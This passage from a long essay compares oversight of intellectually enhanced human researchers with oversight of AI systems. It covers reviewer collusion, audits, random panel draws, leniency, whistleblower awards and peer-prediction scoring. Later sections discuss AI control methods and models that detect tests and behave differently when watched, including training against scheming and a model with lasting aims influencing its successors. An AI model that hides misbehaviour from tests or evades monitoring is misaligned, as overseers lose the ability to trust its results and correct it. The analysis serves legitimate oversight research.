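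More recent figures on misconduct are mostly about individuals. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that in March 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning caught about 2 percent of its authors breaking its rules by using AI to write reviews, and rejected their papers. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers for AI systems to include telltale phrases. These reviewers were saving themselves work, and nothing suggests that they coordinated. The true share of rule-breakers was probably higher, since the method caught only people who gave the paper to an AI system and left the phrases in.

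The collusion ring that Littman describes is good evidence that highly able people will collude for a reward as small as getting a conference paper accepted. An overseer can't infer from it how many enhanced researchers would do the same, particularly on work that lives depend on.

### What enhancement would change

The most important difference may be that there would be few enhanced researchers. Suppose that everyone writes one paper per round and reviews three, and that the overseer assigns papers at random. The chance that an author will next review someone who has just reviewed her is about 0.2 percent in a pool of 5,000 and 66 percent in a pool of twelve. Conference colluders have to interfere with the assignment of papers because they would otherwise rarely review each other's work, but a dozen enhanced researchers would often review each other's work even if nobody interfered.

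A small pool also makes it easier for colluders to become the majority. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* notes that its statistical methods need most reviewers to be honest, because a ring that forms the majority determines what normal reviewing looks like. A ring would need about 2,500 members to form a majority at one of Littman's conferences, but only seven in a pool of twelve.

If the first enhanced researchers attended the same special schools, they might have known each other since childhood. The Swedish grants study suggests that such ties would affect their reviews even if nobody asked for a favour. It is only a guess that societies would educate them together.

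Enhanced reviewers would also belong to a conspicuous and possibly unpopular minority. If the public blamed all enhanced people for one person's fraud, even an honest reviewer might hesitate to report it. The doctors' survey shows that professionals sometimes keep quiet about dangerous colleagues, but doctors aren't a minority under suspicion. Suspicion might plausibly make enhanced people protect one another, but this hasn't been tested.

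Long careers would raise the value of mutual leniency. With D at 0.9, five rounds of favours are worth 4.1 times b, and thirty rounds are worth 9.6 times b. Most of this effect would occur in any stable group of specialists. Enhancement would add to it only if enhanced people stayed in the same small field for longer, perhaps because nobody else could do the work.

There is better evidence that intelligence itself helps people sustain cooperation. In 2019 Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported experiments in which people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains in the short run by betraying the other but both do better if they keep cooperating. They grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test, and the higher-scoring groups cooperated much more as they gained experience. A reviewer faces the same kind of choice when deciding whether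 to give up a reward today to keep a colleague's favours.

But cooperation in that game hurt nobody, whereas colluding reviewers would deceive the overseer and perhaps endanger the public. The players were also ordinary people, and each could see what the other had done after every round. A reviewer often can't tell whether a colleague let a flaw pass out of kindness or missed it, which makes tacit leniency harder to maintain. Enhanced researchers might be better at telling the difference, since they would know which flaws their colleagues should have noticed. They might also predict which flaws the others would keep quiet about, which would make shared silence less risky, but nobody has tested either possibility.

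### Rivalry, differing values and secrets

Researchers also have strong reasons to attack each other's work, because they compete for credit and showing that a famous colleague is wrong can make a career. The two camps in the consciousness experiments quarrelled in public despite having agreed on the rules, and Scholze and Stix told a respected mathematician that his life's work had a gap in it. These cases show that able people in small specialties don't always protect one another, but both were open disputes between people who had little to gain from staying on good terms.

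If enhancement were widely available, as Benson-Tilsen hopes, enhanced researchers would come from families with different religions, politics and nationalities, and might have little in common besides ability. An overseer couldn't assume this of the first few dozen, who might share the values of the people most eager to use the technology.

Large conspiracies are also difficult to keep secret. If each member has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing the secret, independently of the others, a group of three has a 55 percent chance of keeping it for ten years, and a group of thirty has about a 0.2 percent chance. The 2 percent is made up, and loyal friends would probably leak less, but the chance of exposure rises quickly with the size of the group, so a bargain among all enhanced researchers is unlikely to last. This argument is less reassuring for a specialty in which only three people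 can judge a result, and it doesn't apply to shared silence, because nobody knows what the others have kept to themselves.

The danger of the work may do more to discourage collusion. A reviewer who would overlook a weak paper to please a friend has a strong reason to report a mistake in the controller that could kill them both. Reviewers who tacitly go easy on each other are therefore most likely to overlook minor faults, but they might mistake a serious fault for a minor one, or several minor faults might combine into a serious one.

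This protection fails when a flaw would harm other people but benefit the reviewers. Suppose a flaw would give enhanced people lasting control over a powerful AI system. A reviewer who wanted that control would lose it by reporting the flaw. The overseer could offer her a reward for reporting it, but the reward would have to be worth more to her than the control.

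## Making collusion harder and exposing it

Most collusion would probably be over things like a friend's promotion or an easier review next year, rather than control of a superintelligent system. An overseer can make such collusion much less worthwhile, and should start by deciding who chooses and pays the reviewers.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from a private firm, which measures their air and water pollution and reports to the regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly $800, but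 factories paid about $480 on average, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants, assigned each one a random auditor, and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

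Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29 percent of readings. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59 percent. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

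Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to improve even when auditors told the truth about them.

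Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The bonus probably helped, because auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as it began, but it had no separate comparison group. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant, including some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant.

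An overseer of enhanced researchers could copy the first two changes immediately by choosing the reviewers itself and paying them enough for a thorough review. Re-checks would be harder to copy because a pollution reading has a right answer, which the college staff could find with the same instruments the auditors used. If a re-check always exposes a false report, re-checking 20 percent of reports deters a self-interested cheat when the penalty is more than four times the gain. The penalty must be 16 times the gain when checkers notice only 30 percent of flaws.

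The overseer should therefore use re-checks mainly where someone can repeat the work, such as a calculation or a test of the controller program. For a conceptual argument, the re-checker would have to be another enhanced researcher, who might also be colluding. Duflo and colleagues warn that their re-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the system had lasted longer. An overseer could have a third group repeat a few of the re-checks, but a small pool would soon run out of people with no ties to the others.

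### Drawing reviewers at random

Reviewers may be able to influence whose papers they review, even if authors can't choose their reviewers. In the collusion ring that Littman described, reviewers tried to get assigned to their friends' papers. Large conferences usually give each pairing of a reviewer and a paper a similarity score, based on how well the reviewer's expertise and stated interests fit the paper. Software then finds the assignment with the highest total score, so a reviewer can raise her chance of getting a paper by claiming a strong interest in it.

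Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed that organisers set a maximum probability for each pairing of reviewer and paper. Software finds the probabilities that give the highest expected total score within those limits, then uses them to draw an assignment at random. With a limit of 50 percent, a reviewer who lies about her interests has at most an even chance of getting the paper she wants. On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, this limit kept 90.8 percent of the best possible total score.

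The loss of expertise could be much larger in a small pool. Suppose each paper needs three reviewers and only three people understand the subject well. With a 50 percent limit, those three would fill an average of only 1.5 of the three places, and the rest would go to people who understand the subject less well. The limit also can't be very low. In a pool of twelve, people have an average 25 percent chance of reviewing a given paper, so a limit below that would leave places on the panel empty.

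The size of the pool also affects how often colluders end up together. Suppose six of the eligible reviewers collude with the author, and the overseer draws a panel at random:

| Pool | Panel | Everyone on the panel colludes | Most of the panel colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 30 | 5 | 0.004% | 4% |
| 12 | 3 | 9% | 50% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.8% | 50% |

Suppose reviewers are drawn at random from a pool of twelve, six of whom are colluding. If a majority can approve the work, the colluders will succeed half the time, and a larger panel won't help. If approval has to be unanimous, one honest reviewer is enough to stop them, provided she notices the flaw. Going from three reviewers to five then cuts the colluders' chance of filling the panel from 9 percent to 0.8 percent, but it occupies almost half the pool.

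A unanimity rule also gives every reviewer a veto. Jecmen and colleagues describe "torpedo reviewing", in which people try to review work they dislike to get it rejected. If one reviewer objects, an overseer could have trusted people examine the disputed point, and reject the work only if the objection holds up or nobody can resolve it. Even an honest reviewer would then need to explain the objection well enough for less able people to follow.

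Even a small chance of drawing a panel made up entirely of colluders adds up over many papers. If the chance is 0.5 percent per paper, there is a 39 percent chance that it happens at least once in 100 papers. An author who can resubmit rejected work also has another chance of getting such a panel each time, so the overseer should give each new panel the earlier objections.

The overseer can also keep likely allies apart. Jecmen and colleagues show that software can efficiently find the best random assignment in which no two reviewers from the same group, such as a university, judge the same paper. More complicated restrictions on who may serve together can make the problem too hard to solve for a large conference. A pool of twelve people has only 220 possible panels of three, so this hardly matters there. A bigger difficulty is that all twelve might have attended the same school, in which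 case no assignment could separate them by school.

Assigning reviewers at random takes little effort and works even if nobody knows who is colluding. But it can't help if every eligible reviewer wants the same flaw to go uncorrected. An author might also approach reviewers after the draw, so the overseer should keep the reviewers' names secret until they submit their reports. If the pool is very small, the author could still approach everyone in it.

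### Paying people to break ranks

Governments face a similar problem with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Many governments now offer leniency, reducing or waiving penalties for firms that confess and help convict the others. The first to confess usually gets the best terms. The United States greatly strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* calls the change that followed a "leniency revolution", because self-reporting largely replaced complaints, audits and surprise raids as the normal way to uncover cartels.

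Leniency works by making colluders afraid of one another. Suppose two reviewers have agreed to approve each other's work. The deal is worth 30 to each of them, exposure would cost each of them 100, and the overseer has a 10 percent chance of exposing them without help. If both keep quiet, silence is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to each. If the overseer promises to forgive the first to confess, a reviewer who confesses ends up with zero, while one whose partner confesses first loses 100. Let t be the chance that her partner is about to confess. She does better by confessing if

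100t > 20(1 − t),

which means that t is more than one in six. In a ring of six people, she would reach that threshold if each of the other five had only about a 3.6 percent chance of confessing. Large rings are therefore much more fragile, provided that members don't trust each other completely. Two old friends might ignore the offer. But if the overseer also pays more than 20 for a confession, each does better by confessing even if she is certain that the other would keep quiet.

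It is hard to tell whether leniency prevents cartels, because nobody can count the ones that go undiscovered. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how cartels form and collapse, and compares the model's predictions with every American cartel case over 20 years. An effective programme should produce a burst of discoveries as existing cartels confess, then fewer discoveries as firms form fewer new ones. The records were consistent with both better detection and better deterrence. This is decent evidence, but it depends on the model, and other changes in enforcement or the economy could also affect the number of cases. Brenner studied European cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme had made collusion harder, but his data included little of the period after the programme was revised in 2002.

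Colluders can also exploit leniency. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows that under some rules firms might form "sacrificial cartels" in unimportant products and confess to those in order to protect more valuable ones. Enhanced reviewers might likewise confess to trading favours on a few minor papers and keep quiet about the controller. The overseer should therefore forgive only what a person has confessed to, and re-check the rest of her reviews.

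Someone who knows about collusion but took no part in it has no penalty to escape, so she may need a whistleblower award to report it. Suppose that reporting her colleagues would cost her $500,000, with $200,000 in lost favours and $300,000 in damage to her career. If investigators have a 50 percent chance of confirming a true report, the award has to be more than $1 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays awards of this size by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases. A research overseer would rarely collect large fines, so it would have to set the money aside in advance.

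Large awards tempt people to make things up. If investigators wrongly confirm 5 percent of false accusations, a $1 million award makes each one worth $50,000 on average. The overseer could discourage false accusations by penalising everyone whose report it can't confirm, but this would also punish some people who told the truth, so the award would have to rise to compensate them for the risk. Let L be what an honest whistleblower loses by coming forward, c the chance that investigators confirm a true report, and f the chance that they confirm a false one. The smallest award that encourages true reports while a penalty deters false ones is

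L(1 − f) / (c − f).

With L at $500,000 and c at 50 percent, the award is about $1.06 million if f is 5 percent, $1.75 million if f is 30 percent and $5.5 million if f is 45 percent. If investigators can't tell true reports from false ones at all, no award is large enough, and the overseer is in roughly that position when the collusion consists of shared silence.

An overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by paying people for reporting flaws instead of for accusing others of collusion, as it would pay a fault-finding team. Trusted people can then confirm a flaw without working out why earlier reviewers said nothing. Awards for exposing collusion should require evidence that others can check, such as messages or payments. The overseer should also refuse to pay anyone who started a colluding group, because otherwise somebody could set one up in order to report it.

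### Scoring reviews against other reviews

All these measures need some way to tell whether a reviewer did honest work. When nobody knows the right answer, an overseer might compare reviewers' reports with one another, a method economists call peer prediction. In the simplest version, each reviewer earns money when her verdict matches that of another reviewer chosen at random. If she expects the other reviewer to read the work carefully and report honestly, her best chance of matching is usually to do the same.

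This version discourages unusual opinions. A reviewer who finds a subtle gap may expect everyone else to miss it, and can improve her chance of a match by not reporting it. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which deals with this problem by asking each person what they think and what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

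For example, suppose ten enhanced reviewers judge whether an argument has a serious gap. Three say yes and predict that 30 percent will say yes. Seven say no and predict that 15 percent will say yes. The score for an answer is

log₂(actual share / typical predicted share),

where the typical prediction is the geometric mean, a kind of average that suits ratios. The typical prediction for yes is about 18.5 percent, and the actual share is 30 percent, so each person who said yes scores 0.7. The typical prediction for no is about 80 percent, and the actual share is 70 percent, so each person who said no loses 0.2. They lose another 0.1 because their predictions were less accurate.

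The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who has found a gap will reasonably give a higher estimate of how many others have found it than someone who hasn't. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is, which makes honesty her best strategy if everyone else is honest. Prelec's proof needs very many respondents, but other researchers have since designed versions for groups as small as three.

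These schemes reward honesty only when enough other people are honest. Suppose a thorough review takes effort worth $4,000 to the reviewer, and each match pays $10,000. If honest reviewers match 80 percent of the time, each gains $4,000 per review on average. If they all agree to approve everything without reading it, each gains $10,000 per review. Anyone who breaks the agreement and reports a real flaw is paid nothing for that review.

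Designers have tried to prevent this by paying less for matches when everyone gives the same answer every time. Reviewers can get around such rules by varying their answers together. They might object to every paper whose title has an odd number of letters, which takes no effort and looks much like real disagreement about quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is unavoidable for a broad class of schemes that use only the reviewers' reports. Such schemes can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something irrelevant, so in some situations every reviewer will do better by coordinating than by telling the truth. In some experiments people reported honestly, but in another they coordinated on useless answers.

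The solution is to check some reviews against a trusted answer. Suppose that when a review is checked, a thorough reviewer earns an average of $20,000 more than one who coordinated. If all unchecked reviews earn the same flat fee, a thorough review is worth the $4,000 of effort when the overseer checks more than 20 percent of reviews, whatever the other reviewers do.

Paying for matches on the unchecked reviews makes this harder. Suppose a lone honest reviewer matches the coordinating group only half the time, so she gives up an average of $5,000 on each unchecked review. If p is the share of reviews that the overseer checks, she gains by breaking ranks only if

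20,000p − 4,000 > 5,000(1 − p),

so the overseer has to check more than 36 percent. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this for all the schemes of this type that they knew of, under fairly natural conditions. They also report that checking some reports and paying a flat reward for the rest worked well over three years in a large university class, where students graded one another.

Peer prediction may still save money when collusion is unlikely and trusted answers are expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) compares peer prediction with spot checks by rating a peer-prediction scheme from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the scheme does no better than paying people at random, and 1 means it does as well as checking every answer. An overseer worried about collusion should rely on spot checks against trusted answers.

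Those checks need trusted answers that are right, or at least not wrong in a consistent direction. The overseer can get them from planted errors, repeated calculations and experiments that have since produced a result. It shouldn't get them by asking unenhanced people hard conceptual questions. If most unenhanced experts share a mistaken view, paying enhanced reviewers to agree with them would reward repeating the mistake. But if the overseer never checks conceptual work, reviewers will learn that they can safely coordinate on it.

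### Signs of collusion and their innocent explanations

Within whatever limits the law sets on watching employees, an overseer can look for patterns in the reviews. Each has at least one innocent explanation, which the overseer should test before accusing anyone:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside the pass mark | Authors stop improving their work once it will pass | Have outsiders measure a sample again |
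| Reviews take less time than a careful reading should | The reviewer is very fast or already knows the subject | Ask her to explain a few steps chosen at random |
| People keep praising one another's work | They share a specialty, or the work is good | Compare their verdicts with those of randomly drawn reviewers |
| Several reviewers miss the same planted error | They had the same training | Plant a similar error in work by someone they have no ties to |
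| Reviewers raise fewer objections each year | Authors have learned to fix faults first | Plant equally difficult errors every year |
| A reviewer keeps asking for one author's papers | She is an expert on the subject | Offer her papers on the same subject by other authors |

The Gujarat auditors' reports showed the first sign. They put particle levels at 73 percent of the old-system plants between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range, which ruled out the innocent explanation that plants were saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39 percent of plants in that range, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings, so some auditors were probably still misreporting.

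The low price of audits resembled the second sign, since it suggested that auditors weren't doing all the work. An overseer could easily mistake a short review by an enhanced researcher for an incomplete one, because the researcher might be able to check in an afternoon what takes other people a month.

Patterns of mutual praise are especially hard to interpret in a small pool. Jecmen and colleagues note that even conferences have so little data on each reviewer that individual statistics may be too noisy to reveal fraud. Suppose twelve honest researchers have each reviewed eight pieces by every other member, and reviewers approve 70 percent of all work. The chance that a reviewer approves all eight pieces by a particular author is about 6 percent. There are 132 pairings of reviewer and author, so about seven or eight would have a perfect record by chance. An overseer who accused everyone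 with such a record would accuse several honest people. A better response is to send some of the approved work to new reviewers and see whether they find serious flaws.

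## How overseeing people differs from overseeing AI systems

Debate, prover-verifier training and much of AI control were designed for systems that a developer can copy, reset and alter, which nobody can do to a person. For example, a dozen researchers write too few reviews for an overseer to tell collusion from luck. AI developers can avoid this problem by having a system review the same paper ten thousand times and counting the results. People are easier to oversee in other ways, because a person can go to prison and there would be far fewer enhanced researchers than copies of an AI model.

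### Copying and resetting

A developer who wants to know how often an AI reviewer lets a friend's mistake through can start 10,000 copies from the same saved state and give each one the same test. If every copy passes, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 0.03 percent. If an enhanced human reviewer passes 30 such tests, her overseer can be 95 percent confident only that her failure rate is below 10 percent. She also knows about the earlier tests when she takes the later ones.

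Copies of an AI system also make comparisons easier. A developer can give them the same paper under different authors' names and see whether the verdicts change. A person would recognise the paper the second time, so the overseer has to compare different papers or different reviewers. If reviewers approve 80 percent of their friends' work and 70 percent of equally good work by strangers, the overseer would need about 290 reviews of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Twelve people who each write twenty reviews a year would take almost two and a half years to write all 580. This is a problem for both trusted monitoring and rival teams, because the overseer needs to know how often reviewers miss or excuse a flaw.

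When the debaters are people, debate loses a defence against ambiguous wording. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but together they count 5 twice. Irving and colleagues, working with Barnes in 2019, found that dishonest human debaters often evaded challenges in this way. In one physics debate, the displacement "due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings, and the debater switched between them.

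One proposal lets Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, for example about whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't pick the meaning that will be useful later. Alice then has to either keep to the copy's meaning, which exposes the false step, or contradict the copy in front of the judge.

Human debaters can't be copied, so two substitutes have been proposed. One is to go back to the earlier point, have Alice commit to an answer, and replay the debate from there. This needs good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep going back. The other gives each debater a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her partner answers the same question, and Bob wins if his own partner can tell the two answers apart. The partner method was untested when it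 was proposed, and a reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater who expects to lose should always challenge.

An overseer could get some of the same benefit by having both experts define their main terms in writing before either knows which points the other will challenge, though this would help only with terms that someone thought to define.

Resetting also helps with prover-verifier schemes, except when the output is a proof that Lean can check. If a developer resets an AI system before every question and removes any randomness, its answer to one question can't depend on the other questions. The system then behaves like a fixed list of answers, which complexity theorists call an oracle. Babai and colleagues explain that a verifier can check as much with an oracle as with two separated provers. A developer could therefore check with one system what an overseer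 of people can check only by questioning two researchers in separate rooms.

### Memory and long plans

People remember tests and tell others about them. Suppose a fault-finding team notices 30 percent of flaws on its own, but already knows a quarter of the planted errors from colleagues. It will report about 48 percent of the planted errors, so the overseer will greatly overestimate its skill. To avoid this, the overseer would need to plant new errors for every test. A developer can reuse a test on a fresh copy of an AI system, as long as the test hasn't leaked into the system's training data.

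Enhanced researchers could also talk to each other in the evenings and at weekends. This would most weaken oversight that relies on rival teams, because those teams have to stay independent for months.

A person can also plan over decades. She might do honest work for twenty years, earn a place on the committee that approves the final design, and deceive the overseer once. Developers usually replace an AI model much sooner than that, though a model with lasting aims might try to influence its successors. Long careers weaken trusted monitoring in particular, since checking a sample of someone's work rarely catches a single deceptive act. They also give debaters time to study their judges. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model that hasn't learned a judge's habits, but an overseer of people can only change the judges.

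### Correcting a fault

Anthropic described in 2025 how a developer might handle an early AI system with roughly the abilities of a human expert. The developer would build many largely independent defences to detect and respond to early signs of misalignment, including audits of the model's internals, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If the developer finds a fault this way, it can retrain or withdraw the model, or return to an earlier version.

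An overseer who catches an enhanced researcher cheating can warn her, retrain her as an employer retrains staff, or dismiss her. She keeps everything she knows, including any dangerous discovery, and may take it to another employer. Dismissing her may also mean losing one of the few people who understand the subject. These limits affect every protocol, but especially prover-verifier schemes that rely on training.

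Retraining an AI system isn't a sure remedy either. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research in which training models against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. The models may therefore have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests, in which case they might behave worse outside them.

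### Inspecting a mind

Developers can read the reasoning that many AI models write before they answer, and can measure and change the activity inside the model. They have no comparable way to inspect a person. The polygraph is the best-known attempt, and a committee of the US National Research Council showed in 2003 why it is poor at screening employees. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a polygraph set to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, even under fairly generous assumptions about the test's accuracy. At that rate, about one in six honest researchers would fail.

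Overseers can see only part of what happens inside an AI system, though, and several papers from 2026 show that models can often detect when they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report this for leading models in *EvalDetectBench* and offer a way to measure it. If a model behaves differently in tests, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

Developers usually look for signs of this by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites an alignment evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 percent of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very low rates in its own tests but treats them as a lower bound, because models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*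 (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about tests in training can make them behave more safely, even when they never mention a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on its alignment.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then made it behave normally by adjusting its internal activity. Overseers of people have no comparable method. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because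 they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves.

Some tests would look suspicious to people as well as to models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that the worst risks arise in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably guess that such a task is a test. An enhanced researcher who suddenly found an unguarded copy of a superintelligent system would probably guess the same. Developers and overseers therefore can't safely use a staged temptation to predict how a model or person would respond to a real one. They do better to rely on checks that still work when the model or person knows about them, such as Freivalds' test or a random audit of real work.

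### What the overseer gains

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) argues that social norms and institutions make delegating work to people "tolerably safe". These norms and institutions don't yet restrain AI systems, whose pace, scale and opacity also make them hard to supervise. Delegating to people still carries risk, since the same norms and institutions allowed the collusion ring that Littman described and the false pollution reports in Gujarat.

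Pace and scale matter most for trusted monitoring. Forty researchers who each finish one piece of work a month produce 480 a year. If a careful review takes two weeks, twenty full-time reviewers could review them all. Nobody could carefully review everything from 10,000 AI agents that each finish a piece every day. The overseer keeps this advantage only if the researchers do most of the work themselves. An enhanced researcher with a thousand AI assistants could produce more than reviewers can read as easily as an AI company could.

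People also have a life history. An employer can ask former teachers and colleagues how a candidate treated people who could do nothing for her, or how she behaved when a project failed. Much of this happened before she had any reason to impress an overseer, but it doesn't prove good character, since someone brought up to join an alignment project might have felt watched from childhood. Overseers can still use it to help choose debaters and reviewers without obvious ties to each other.

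Audits and measures against collusion improve the most when the overseer is dealing with people instead of AI systems, because people have a lot to lose. If reviewers have a 6 percent chance of catching a flaw, the threat of losing a $3 million pension deters a purely self-interested researcher from planting any flaw worth less than about $190,000 to her. Prison, disgrace or separation from her family would deter her from planting more valuable ones. Offering leniency to the first colluder who confesses also depends on the fear of punishment. A court can punish an AI company, but it isn't clear whether a fine or a prison sentence could deter an AI system. Outsiders could also threaten a researcher's family to pressure her, so the overseer would need to protect its employees as well as watch them.

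Rival teams should benefit from the differences between people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three AI models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for effective checkers, any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth at most 1.3 independent ones, while the limit for people would be between 3.3 and 10. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other studies with different questions.

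Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that people can't easily look up. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Combining all 15 models would have made the typical bias almost four times smaller if their biases had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't shrink at all.

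Enhancement might remove some of this advantage. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers, designs and sizes. The same might be true of people, so an overseer shouldn't assume that enhanced teams' errors will differ as much as ordinary forecasters' do.

### Would human motives survive enhancement?

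Most of these gains depend on enhanced researchers wanting roughly what other people want. Carlsmith suggests that enhancing people might produce researchers with human-like values by default, whereas AI developers have to work out how to instil them. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument, based on humans having similar brains and emotions.

A study of exceptionally able people provides some support for it. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By age 38, 44 percent had doctorates, and many had become professors, doctors, lawyers or executives. Judging from their careers, they wanted familiar things and sought them through familiar institutions. But careers are weak evidence of what people do when nobody can check. The 1-in-10,000 cutoff is also about 3.7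 standard deviations above the mean, roughly half the level that Benson-Tilsen hopes for.

Selecting strongly for intelligence could also change other traits by accident, because many genetic variants affect more than one trait. Suppose the genetic influences on IQ and on distrust of strangers had a correlation of 0.1, too small to notice in ordinary life. Raising the genetic component of IQ by five standard deviations would raise the genetic component of distrust by half a standard deviation on average. The 0.1 figure is made up, and the real correlation might be zero or negative. An overseer could look for such changes in people with modest enhancements before anyone attempted larger ones.

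An enhanced person's motives might restrain her less even if they stayed the same. Fear of punishment depends on the chance of being caught. If her ability reduced that chance from 6 percent to 1 percent, the penalty needed to deter her would rise from 16 times her gain to 99 times. Shame depends partly on whether the people she respects would disapprove, and she might come to respect only other enhanced people. The known range of human motives is therefore a weak reason to skip checks on work that could cause a catastrophe, even though it is a good reason to expect most enhanced researchers to be decent colleagues.

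### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find errors in AI research harder to spot than errors in human research, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. These reasons apply to enhanced people to different degrees.

The most serious problem for an overseer of people is that a solution may depend on arguments that unenhanced people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI systems might use alien concepts, or rules of thumb learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. Enhanced researchers would have learned the same languages and mathematics as everyone else, so they might be better than AI systems at explaining a new concept to people. But governments would employ them largely because they could think of things nobody else could. If the only correct argument about a superintelligent system is too hard for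 any unenhanced person, it won't help that a human wrote it. Debate and trusted monitoring would both fail on such an argument, and a formal proof would help only with the parts that someone could state exactly.

Optimisation pressure also applies to people, but less strongly than to AI systems. Developers reward AI systems for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones those judges miss. Scientists learn what referees like, but from dozens of reviews over a career instead of many thousands of rewards in training. An enhanced researcher might need fewer reviews, because she could work out how a referee would react.

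Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make alien mistakes. For example, an AI agent writing a test for hidden misbehaviour might give it a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Enhanced people would probably make more familiar mistakes, which would make trusted monitoring easier, but a reviewer might still be surprised by what enhanced people consider too obvious to write down.

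A fourth reason is the volume of research that AI systems produce, which creates more errors in total, pressures reviewers to hurry, and makes it harder to see how results depend on each other. A few dozen people working without large teams of AI agents would cause little of this trouble.

The remaining reason is that AI research may be more correlated, because AI agents share training data and often the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Enhanced researchers would share less, but Bowkis and colleagues list two other sources of correlation that don't depend on who does the research. Human reviewers share biases, and separate papers often share assumptions and methods. If the papers all rely on the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training, for example, their conclusions may all fail at once when a later model can. Rival teams would protect against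 this only if one of them had worked without the assumption.

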